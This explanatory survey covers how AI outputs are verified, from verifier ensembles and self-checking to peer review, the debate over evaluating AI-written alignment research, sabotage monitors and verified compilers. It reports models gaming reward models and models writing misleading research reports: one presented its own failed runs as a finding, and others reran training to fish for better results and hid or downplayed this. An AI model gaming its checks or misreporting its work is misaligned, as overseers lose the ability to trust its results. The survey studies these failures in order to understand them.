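Weaver estimates the weights from how often the checkers agree, using almost no information about which answers are right. For example, two checkers that make unrelated mistakes agree on 82% of answers if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 52% if each is right 60% of the time. With at least three checkers, one can calculate each checker's accuracy from the agreement rates. Weaver also needs labelled answers to a few questions, typically 5 or 10, to estimate what fraction of the generator's answers are right.

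In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten top reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

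Weaver came within about four percentage points of a perfect checker, while a simple average of ten highly ranked reward models barely beat taking the first answer. Running so many checkers takes a lot of compute, but a small model trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute. *FUSE* (2026) presents a method that needs no labelled answers.

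Weaver did less well on very hard problems, where few of the 100 answers were right. Adding checkers also brought diminishing gains, because the checkers tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

When judges share mistakes, adding more judges can make the result worse. Suppose each judge accepts 95% of right answers. Every judge rejects two thirds of the wrong answers, but each has a 70% chance of accepting any of the rest. If 30% of all answers are right, then 64% of the answers that one judge accepts are right. A majority vote among a very large number of judges would accept every right answer, but also that entire misleading third of the wrong ones, so only 56% of accepted answers would be right. More votes help only if they raise t by a larger factor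 than f. In Iyengar's tests with real judges, extra votes lowered the achievable share of right answers on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

### How well models check their own answers

People often assume that an AI model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a formal measure, the generation-verification gap. It is the model's accuracy after it has filtered its own answers, minus its accuracy before. For a single question and a checker that accepts or rejects, the gap is

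pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p.

This is positive only if t is greater than f, meaning that the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same name for almost the opposite quantity, the share of questions where the model produced a right answer but the checker failed to pick it, so a large gap in their sense is bad rather than good.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of different sizes. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work. With some ways of asking for a verdict, larger models closed a larger share of the gap to perfect accuracy the more computing power was used to train them.

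A check that is easy in theory may still be hard for a model. Checking a completed 4 × 4 Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers. Yet among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, benefited from checking, and its accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. The smaller models could not check solutions reliably enough.

Repeatedly training a model on answers it had accepted brought the gap close to zero within two or three rounds. The model's answers also became less varied, and its chance of getting at least one correct answer in a large sample fell, perhaps because it had rejected some unusual but correct answers.

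Using a different model as the checker helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking themselves, and usually gained most from a checker in a different family, meaning one with a different developer or type of training. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

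Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer mistakes for a separate check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Recalling facts and recognizing them

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than one percentage point. Their explanation was that a model either has learned a fact or has not, so asking it to check adds nothing.

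Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that the gap between recognizing a right answer and producing it depends on how often a model has seen the fact. They trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. For most models, the gap then closed as they learned to produce it too. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers sooner than the ability to recognize them.

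This may explain the trivia result, if most of those facts were either well known to the model or almost entirely new to it. The gap would then appear only for the facts in between.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the gap reversed. The models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model like this, used as a checker, would approve outdated answers even though it would have answered correctly itself.

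They also tested commercial models on stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The false statements contained slightly altered numbers. These are averages over the three subjects, with the models set to low reasoning effort:

| Model | Produced the right answer | Accepted true statements | Accepted false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |
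| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |

GPT 5.4 Nano accepted false statements more often than true ones, so its approval was evidence against a statement. More reasoning did not reliably help. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true statements but also 57% of false ones.

The raw gap between the first column and the average score on true and false statements is misleading, because guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right but almost never produces an exact basketball score. The acceptance rates are more useful. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and accepted 12% of false ones. If it accepted its own right and wrong answers at the same rates, keeping only the accepted answers would raise the share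 that are right from 50% to 87%. The trivia result and the comparison of model families suggest that it would do worse.

### How selection finds a checker's errors

So far f has been a fixed number, but choosing the answer with the highest score makes a checker's errors matter more. An answer can score high because it is good or because the checker overrates it. With more candidates, a badly overrated answer is more likely to get the highest score.

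Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. Each task had a hidden program made of four operations, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's score was how many of eight examples it got right. A sound checker ran each candidate on the examples. A learned checker, trained on 1,000 random programs for that task, predicted the score from the operations the candidate contained.

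The simulation picked each checker's highest-scoring candidate out of N. With one candidate, the average true score was 0.08. With 2,048 candidates, the sound checker's choice scored 0.83. The true score of the learned checker's choice peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, although the checker's predicted score kept rising.

A larger version of the experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, did not show the same collapse. The true score levelled off at about 0.19 with the weak checker, but with a stronger learned checker it kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, the most tested. Selecting from more candidates can therefore waste effort without making the result worse.

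Reddy M and Karmakar also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write real Python programs and judge them without running them. When it chose between two programs, its choice earned 84% of the better program's test score. When it chose among 32, its choice earned only 73% of the best program's score. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

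On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, the sample included a program that the judge rated 0.8 or higher but that scored 0.2 or lower on the tests, even though nobody had asked the generator to deceive the judge. When the researchers did ask a model to write subtly wrong code, most of it was correct, so that experiment provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

Unlike selection, training against a checker changes the generator. If a certain kind of wrong answer gets a high score, the model learns to produce more of that kind, so a false-positive rate measured before training no longer applies. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model on the scores of a fixed reward model. The scores rose while the model's real performance, measured by running its programs, fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the reward model on the results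 of running 10% of the programs, real performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed reward model.

It also matters which answers a developer uses to correct a checker. In the small simulation, the checker improved more when corrected with the true scores of 150 programs it had ranked highly than with the true scores of 1,500 random programs, because the highly ranked programs showed where the checker was overrating the programs it selected. This advantage did not appear on real code with a very weak checker, whose top-ranked programs revealed little about its mistakes.

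## Open-ended work, where there is no agreed test

When a program passes its first tests but fails better ones, its developers learn that the first tests were too weak. There may be no better test for a research plan, an essay, a business strategy, a philosophical argument or a proposal for keeping an AI system safe, because such work has no specification and nobody knows the right answer when it is judged.

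Without an agreed test, it is hard even to say how good a checker is. The formula for the share of accepted answers that are right includes the checker's false-positive rate, and you can only measure that rate with answers you already know are wrong.

### Disagreement, delay and missed flaws

Suppose a consultant gives a city council a plan to reduce road deaths by closing some streets to cars. The councillors may disagree about what would make the plan good, for example how much extra travel time they would accept to save one life. They will find out only years later whether deaths have fallen, and even then may not know whether the plan was the reason. The plan may also contain a mistake, such as counting the accidents at one junction twice. Everyone would accept that this was a mistake if someone pointed it out, but perhaps nobody will notice it.

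Each of these difficulties needs a different remedy. The council can vote on how much a minute of travel is worth, but a vote won't reveal that the consultant counted a junction twice. A careful second reader might find that error. To learn about the consequences sooner, the council could close two streets for six months. The trial might show what happens to traffic, but two streets probably have too few deaths for a change to show up.

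### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Scientific peer review is one of the few kinds of open-ended judgement that researchers have measured carefully. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers, about a tenth of all submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

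If the committees had picked the same numbers of papers at random, they would have agreed on only about 11 acceptances, so their decisions did reflect something about the papers. But an accepted paper had about an even chance of being rejected by an equally qualified committee.

The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers. Two committees reviewed 882 papers and disagreed on 23% of them. Random choices with the same acceptance rate would have produced about 35% disagreement. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

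These figures don't show why the committees disagreed. One committee may have noticed a flaw that the other missed, or both may have understood the paper equally well but valued different things. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, people who had written two papers together disagreed about a third of the time over which was the better contribution. They presumably knew both papers well, so differing standards probably explain much of their disagreement.

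Cortes and Lawrence later looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no correlation with the number of citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, the scores had some correlation with citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality and took years to accumulate, but they are among the few measures that exist.

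### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss flaws by deliberately adding flaws to papers. Sara Schroter and colleagues did this in a 2008 study with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each of three papers, which they sent to the reviewers over the course of the study. Some reviewers received training between papers, either in person or from a self-teaching package, and a control group received none.

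The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

These rates may understate how many flaws the reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who found one fatal flaw had little reason to list the others. But that explanation doesn't apply to the reviewers who were willing to see the paper published.

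Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding each major error, three reviewers together would still miss about three of the nine. They would probably miss more in practice, because some errors are harder for everyone to see.

Schroter and colleagues also did not try to choose errors that the reviewers would miss, but selecting or training a generator against a checker favours errors that the checker misses.

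### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

An AI model might catch some of these errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. This held for summaries by AI models, ordinary summaries by people, and summaries in which people had planted a subtle flaw.

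The models are now very old, but the paper made a distinction that is still useful. It separated three abilities:

- generating a good answer
- discriminating, which means telling good answers from bad ones
- critiquing, which means pointing out a flaw in a way that a person can confirm

A model may correctly give a summary a low score but be unable to show anyone what is wrong with it. People then have to trust the score, which is what checking was supposed to avoid. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this problem even in their largest models, which seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, including of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize.

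In a talk the following year, Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, proposed a general way to measure whether such help works. It combines planted errors with a randomized trial:

1. Take a real request and an AI model's real response to it.
2. Make a second version of the response with a subtle flaw in it.
3. Show an evaluator one of the two versions, chosen at random, with or without AI help.
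4. Record whether the evaluator finds the flaw.

The researchers know where the flaw is, so they can score the evaluators on a task that otherwise has no answer key. An audience member objected that an assistant might learn to recognize that someone has altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. The method also tests only for flaws that a person or a model planted.

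### Training a model on its own taste in stories

Judgements too unreliable to certify a single piece of work can still improve a generator. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better short stories without human feedback or a stronger model as a teacher. A frozen copy of the same model served as the judge.

The first experiment tested whether the model could recognize a better story than it usually wrote. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, the outside authority, preferred these picks to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. Stories have no true score, so this shows only that a small model's choices agree with a much stronger model's.

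The usual way to train on such judgements is to give the judge a rubric (a list of criteria) and reward the model for its total score. When Motwani and colleagues did this for story writing, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped getting better after a few hundred training steps. Models trained on a single reasonable criterion, such as character development, kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

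The method therefore changes the target before the model can exploit it. Every 100 steps, it adds a criterion that gets half the total weight, and the older criteria split the other half. With four criteria, the newest counts for 50% and the others for about 17% each. The judge compares each story with the others written for the same prompt rather than giving it a score, and the story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

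Training this way kept improving the stories for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38% of the pairs, so they evidently had similar tastes.

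A verdict can depend on how someone asks for it. In one result, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but when it scored stories against a rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the original 40.8.

Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to HealthBench, a set of conversations about health. The trained model's score rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric. Comparing answers in pairs added little here, since scoring them one at a time gave a rise of 13.4%. This is probably because a typical health criterion, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, is close to a factual question, while whether a story has a clear plot is a matter of degree.

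Even so, the judge is not reliable enough to approve a particular answer. This matters little if a reader gets a slightly worse story, but a patient who gets health advice from a model that wins 70% of comparisons still has to find out whether that advice is right.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work that an employer would have to accept or reject. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human colleagues.

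In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it. Checking the settings would quickly confirm the mistake, but the reader would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

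Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

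The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If Epoch had let one of them choose between its own draft and an employee's, Epoch could have ended up with the worse draft.

These results reflect one organization's standards and a small number of tasks. Another employer might care less about a cluttered chart. But the graders do this work themselves and have to deal with its consequences, so they are better able than most people to notice problems.

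### Leike's case that people can evaluate AI-written alignment research

An important dispute about judging open-ended work concerns alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Developers hope AI models will do much of this research. If people can recognize good research more easily than they can produce it, models can propose ideas and people can keep the sound ones.

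In his talk, Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including academic research. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without knowing how to build one. He also argues that science could hardly work otherwise. If recognizing a good idea were as hard as having one, researchers could not convince one another and would have to wait for everyone to think of the same ideas independently.

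He allows that people may need help, and describes a series of levels. Level one consists of tasks that people can evaluate on their own. Level two consists of tasks they can evaluate with an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, a programmer may be unable to find the bugs in a huge program but able to confirm each bug that an assistant points out. Level-two alignment research would have no flaws that people could confirm if shown them. Level three adds assistants trained at level two, and so on.

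The main weakness, which Leike acknowledges, is that someone has to know which level a task is on, and he does not know how to tell. This matters because an assistant that is trustworthy on one level may not be on the next. He also doubts that people have a good way to work out which economic policies are good, even after centuries of debate.

In an online discussion of his plan, Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weaker one. The strong claim is that people, without help, would accept almost no bad proposals. Missing some good ones would matter less, since a model can always write more. He thought the strong claim was unlikely, but he was fairly optimistic about the weaker one, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

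Even if the weaker claim is true and people are better at judging proposals than at writing them, that may not be enough, because they could still accept many bad ones. The BMJ reviewers would probably have found it easier to spot an error in a trial than to run a trial, but they still missed many errors.

### Wentworth's counting argument

John Wentworth, who gave the example about halting programs, replied with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would take for a good alignment proposal, only a tiny fraction would be good, because being good is a further, complicated requirement. In that sense, it is much easier to write something that looks good than something that is good.

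Another participant illustrated this with made-up figures. Suppose 2^200 documents look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of them would work. A promising document picked at random then has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of working. More careful review leaves fewer promising documents, but even if five years of study by an expert cut their number to 2^150, the chance would be only about 1 in 10^15.

Defenders of Leike's view answered that the same counting argument applies to documents written by people. Most possible documents that would persuade a reviewer are wrong, yet most persuasive papers by competent researchers are not worthless, because researchers don't pick documents at random. The argument also applies equally to every imperfect evaluator, although the evaluator's quality surely matters.

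This reply defeats the counting argument as a prediction, because we can't work out which documents a generator will produce by counting the possible ones. The argument still shows that approval alone can't make a proposal more likely to be sound than a random document that looks good. If the proposal is more likely to be sound, the reason must be something about how its author worked. People usually assume that human colleagues are honestly trying to get things right, but they can't assume this of a model trained to win approval.

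Another critic questioned Leike's point about scientists convincing one another, arguing that people may be too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography suggests. The critic guessed that designing the standard cipher AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning how to recognize a good cipher. Researchers first had to discover the attacks that a cipher must withstand, and they still can't prove that AES is secure. The reply was that recognizing a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is still easier than inventing it.

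Both sides can be right about ciphers. Judging a new design takes fairly little effort once researchers in a field have learned what to look for, but learning that can take decades. Alignment researchers are still at an early stage of this process.

### What buyers fail to notice

Wentworth also disputes that shoppers are good judges. One of his examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere in the building. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and are satisfied. Few realize that a model with two hoses avoids the problem.

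The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the loss was smaller than Wentworth believed, and that one-hose models are cheaper and more convenient, so their buyers may be choosing sensibly. This weakens the example, because to show that buyers had made a mistake, Wentworth would need to know what they would have chosen if they had understood the difference.

Leike's smartphone example has a similar limit. A buyer is the final authority on whether the screen is pleasant to read, but not on whether the phone sends their location to strangers. Judging an alignment proposal is more like judging the phone's privacy, because the flaws that matter most may have no visible effect until a powerful system is in use.

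### Misleading write-ups of AI research

An Epoch AI experiment offers some direct evidence on whether models produce research that looks better than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

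Neither model came close to matching the published technique. Sol's method achieved 15% of the technique's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make some results look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

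The write-ups also made the methods sound newer and more important than they were, mostly by leaving things out, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

Critics of Leike's plan can point out that these models wrote misleading reports without being asked, and his supporters can reply that the researchers caught them. But the researchers had unusual advantages, since they could measure performance, compare it with a known result and read the models' working notes. They would have much less to check in a proposal about systems that nobody has built yet.

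### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

How far people can trust their judgement therefore depends on the kind of research. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement has improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
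| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Working out which future dangers to plan for |

The categories depend on the available evidence, not on how clever the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

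He is fairly optimistic about evaluating normal science, including most experimental work on alignment. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement in such fields, experiments on AI models are quick, and researchers can examine the models' internals. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where people have argued about some questions for centuries without settling them.

Anthropic has shown how well models can do when there is a number to improve. It had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, and scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. For deception, the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate test based on longer conversations. These extra tests make it less likely that the agents merely exploited the scoring.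 People still have to judge whether the scores measure the kinds of deception that would matter most.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if the models aren't trying to sabotage it. The research includes many "fuzzy tasks", which are hard to judge, and errors in these could lead to safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. A company might then release a dangerous system in good faith. Geoffrey Irving, a coauthor, also helped to propose debate between AI systems.

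Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can evaluate and using it to improve their methods for evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results by questioning the model. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also ask models to forecast events that happened after their training cutoff.

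All these tests create an answer key where there would normally be none. They can usefully show that a method fails, but a method that passes might still fail on real conceptual work, which can contain mistakes nobody has thought to plant. Carlsmith wants AI research to be as good as that of the best human experts, which is a lower bar than certainty. Philosophers often agree that a paper is good even when they disagree about its conclusion.

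### Breaking a safety proposal into claims

Suppose a company wants to let an AI model change its software without human review. It proposes to have a second model, called a monitor, watch for sabotage, and argues that this is safe because the monitor caught 990 of 1,000 staged attempts. The argument depends on at least five claims:

| Claim | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The monitor caught 990 of the 1,000 attempts | Run the tests again and count |
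| The monitor had not seen these attempts in training | Search its training data |
| Real sabotage would look like the staged attempts | Compare them with the few known cases and argue about the rest |
| The model has no other way to cause serious harm | Look for one, although failing to find one proves little |
| The remaining risk is worth taking | Weigh the benefits against the harm, which people will do differently |

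Leike's view fits the first two claims well, and part of the fourth. An AI critic can turn a vague worry into specific suggestions that engineers can test, such as that the model could leak passwords through error messages. But the critic may not think of the route that matters, and reviewers are no better at noticing what is missing, as the experiments on missing synonyms showed for AI models.

Wentworth's worry is most serious for the third claim. A thousand staged attempts look impressive, and a reader can easily forget that the people who designed them were guessing. If they guessed wrong, counting the results carefully would not reveal it. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about the fifth claim, so the problem there isn't hidden flaws.

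A reviewer who breaks an argument into parts must also judge how the parts combine. If a conclusion needs 20 separate claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. A reviewer who finds every part convincing may therefore be far too confident in the whole. A reviewer can also be too doubtful when several claims support the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough.

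A company can learn more, and see some of the late consequences sooner, by first trying the system where mistakes do little harm, such as on software that nobody depends on. This works less well for the most serious dangers, because a model may behave differently when it has more power or more opportunity to do harm. Carlsmith notes that developers can try again if a flaw in ordinary AI development ruins a training run, but they may not get a second chance if there is a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

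## Verifying the reasoner itself instead of each answer

If people cannot check an answer, or checking every answer is impractical, they could instead try to verify once that the system producing the answers is correct. Engineers have compared the two approaches closely in compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave, and the bug is hard to find because the program's source code contains no error.

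### Proof and validation in the CompCert compiler

CompCert compiles most of the C language and is meant for critical equipment such as aircraft controls. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the theorem that CompCert's developers proved in Coq. If CompCert produces machine code from a source program, and that program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the machine code behaves as the source program does. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful.

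CompCert translates a program in 14 passes. For each pass, the developers could choose between two kinds of proof:

- **Prove the pass:** for every S and C, if Pass(S) = C, then C behaves like S.
- **Prove a validator:** for every S and C, if Validate(S, C) = true, then C behaves like S.

With a validator, the pass can be untrusted. The compiler runs the validator every time and stops with an error if the validator rejects the result. Any code the compiler produces is therefore as trustworthy as code from a proved pass, but the user may get an error message instead of a program.

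CompCert uses both methods in the pass that assigns values to registers, the processor's few fast storage locations. Suppose a program needs x and y at the same time, and later y and z, but never x and z. Then x and z can share a register, while y needs another. Finding a good assignment for many values is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. An unverified program searches for an assignment, and a simple checker, proved correct, confirms that no two values needed at the same time share a register. The developers proved the rest of the pass correct, including the analysis of which values the program needs when. The checker doesn't measure how good the assignment is, because a poor one only makes the program slower.

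*Fully Verified Instruction Scheduling* (Yang, Shirako and Sarkar, 2024) gives proof sizes for two later projects on this pass. One proved the allocation algorithm itself correct, using 4,300 lines of Coq and another 10,000 lines about the underlying search problem. The other proved a validator correct in 900 lines.

The original CompCert took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. Correctness proofs made up 76% of those lines and the compiler's algorithms 14%, so there were more than five lines of proof for each line of algorithm.

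### A direct proof that turned out to be easier than expected

Another pass, instruction scheduling, reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, left the schedulers untrusted and proved validators correct for two scheduling methods. Each validator expresses the results of the original and reordered instructions as formulas in terms of the starting values. For example, "z = x + y, then t = z × y" gives t = (x + y) × y. If all the formulas match, both versions end in the same state.

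That isn't quite enough. "Set x to 1" and "divide x by 0, then set x to 1" both end by setting x to 1, but the second crashes before it gets there. The validator therefore also lists every operation that could fail, and rejects the new version if it contains one that the original does not.

The work took one person-year and about 11,000 lines. The validators caught errors that Tristan and Leroy had planted in the schedulers, and also a real bug. Validation usually took about as long as scheduling, but with the simpler method, validating an encryption program took around ten times as long as scheduling it (550 milliseconds compared with 56). The formulas can double in size with each instruction, and the validator compared them without recognizing repeated parts.

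Tristan and Leroy believed that proving the schedulers correct directly would be much harder, although they said they had no experience to support this. Sixteen years later, Yang and colleagues produced such a proof for scheduling within a block, a stretch of code without branches. Any permissible reordering is a series of swaps between neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other, so they only had to prove that one such swap is harmless and that the scheduler respects the dependencies.

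Their general framework has about 3,000 lines, and applying it to the simpler scheduling method took another 1,000. The parts of the 2008 work on the same method total about 4,400 lines. So the direct proof was no longer than the proof of the validator, and it removed the need to validate every compilation. It also lets an untrusted routine decide which instructions get priority, because every choice the routine can make is safe.

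Which approach is easier therefore depends partly on what proof techniques people have found. A validator is a good choice when the result is much simpler to describe than the search that finds it, or when the search program changes often, since one validator can work for several versions of a pass.

Both approaches still require trusting the specification. Leroy considered the formal definitions of C and the processor's language the most delicate part of what remained to be trusted.

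### Breitner's two Lean checkers

Joachim Breitner faced the same choice in the summer of 2026, after the discovery of bugs in Lean's kernel. The project to verify the checker lean4lean was unfinished, so on 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify its own work. The new checker was a modified version of nanoda that contained a small proof system for set theory. Whenever it simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. Users would then have to trust only the small proof system instead of the whole checker.

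After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough. Writing and passing around the set-theory statements took a lot of work, and the checker had to repeat checks that an ordinary kernel can skip. For example, to justify the result of applying a function to a value a in set theory, it must prove that a is in the function's domain. An ordinary kernel can rely on Lean's typing rules for this, but the corresponding fact about sets was not enough, so the checker had to work out the types again. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax", because the answer would presumably be right without it.

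His next checker, con-leche, avoids this overhead. Claude wrote it and proved it sound once, under his close supervision. According to de Moura, the theorem shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all of it as true statements about sets. If the set theory is consistent, a contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib with 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

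This worked because a proof checker is small and has an exact specification, and because Mario Carneiro had already described how to interpret Lean's logic in set theory. Two risks remain. The official kernel checks con-leche's soundness proof, and the theorem does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the second risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one checker is unlikely to affect the other.

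*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) also takes this approach in Lean, for another kind of proof certificate. Its checker is proved sound once and then runs as compiled code, so it can handle proofs with tens of thousands of steps. Expanding every step of such a proof into a Lean proof would exhaust the computer's memory.

Compiling a checker to make it faster can enlarge the trusted base. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports that compiled checkers ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the same calculations inside Lean's kernel, but the proof that uses them relies on two compilers, Lean's runtime, and an arithmetic library. In a test with a toy checker, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction because the compiled file came from an older version of the checker's definition. The researchers recalculated about 1% of the real checks without the compiled library. A second proof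 relies only on the kernel.

### What happens with larger programs

Proving ordinary code correct can take many more lines than the code itself. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) verifies short programs for graphics processors, which do most of the calculations in AI models. The programs contain 454 instructions, and their proofs take 34,034 lines, or about 75 lines per instruction.

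At that rate, a program with a million instructions would need 75 million lines of proof. AI can now write proofs of more than 10 million lines, so length alone no longer rules out such a proof. The rate might also fall, because large programs repeat the same patterns. But people would still need an exact statement of what the whole program should do, and would have to repair the proof whenever the program changed. Even con-leche needs this maintenance, because Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel and Breitner has to update con-leche and its proof to match.

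### When verifying the reasoner pays off

By the earlier formula, an accepted answer from an untrusted generator costs (g + v) / p on average, for generation cost g, checking cost v and success rate p. Let F be the extra one-off cost of verifying the reasoner, and r the cost of each answer it then produces. Over N answers, the verified reasoner is cheaper if

F / N + r < (g + v) / p.

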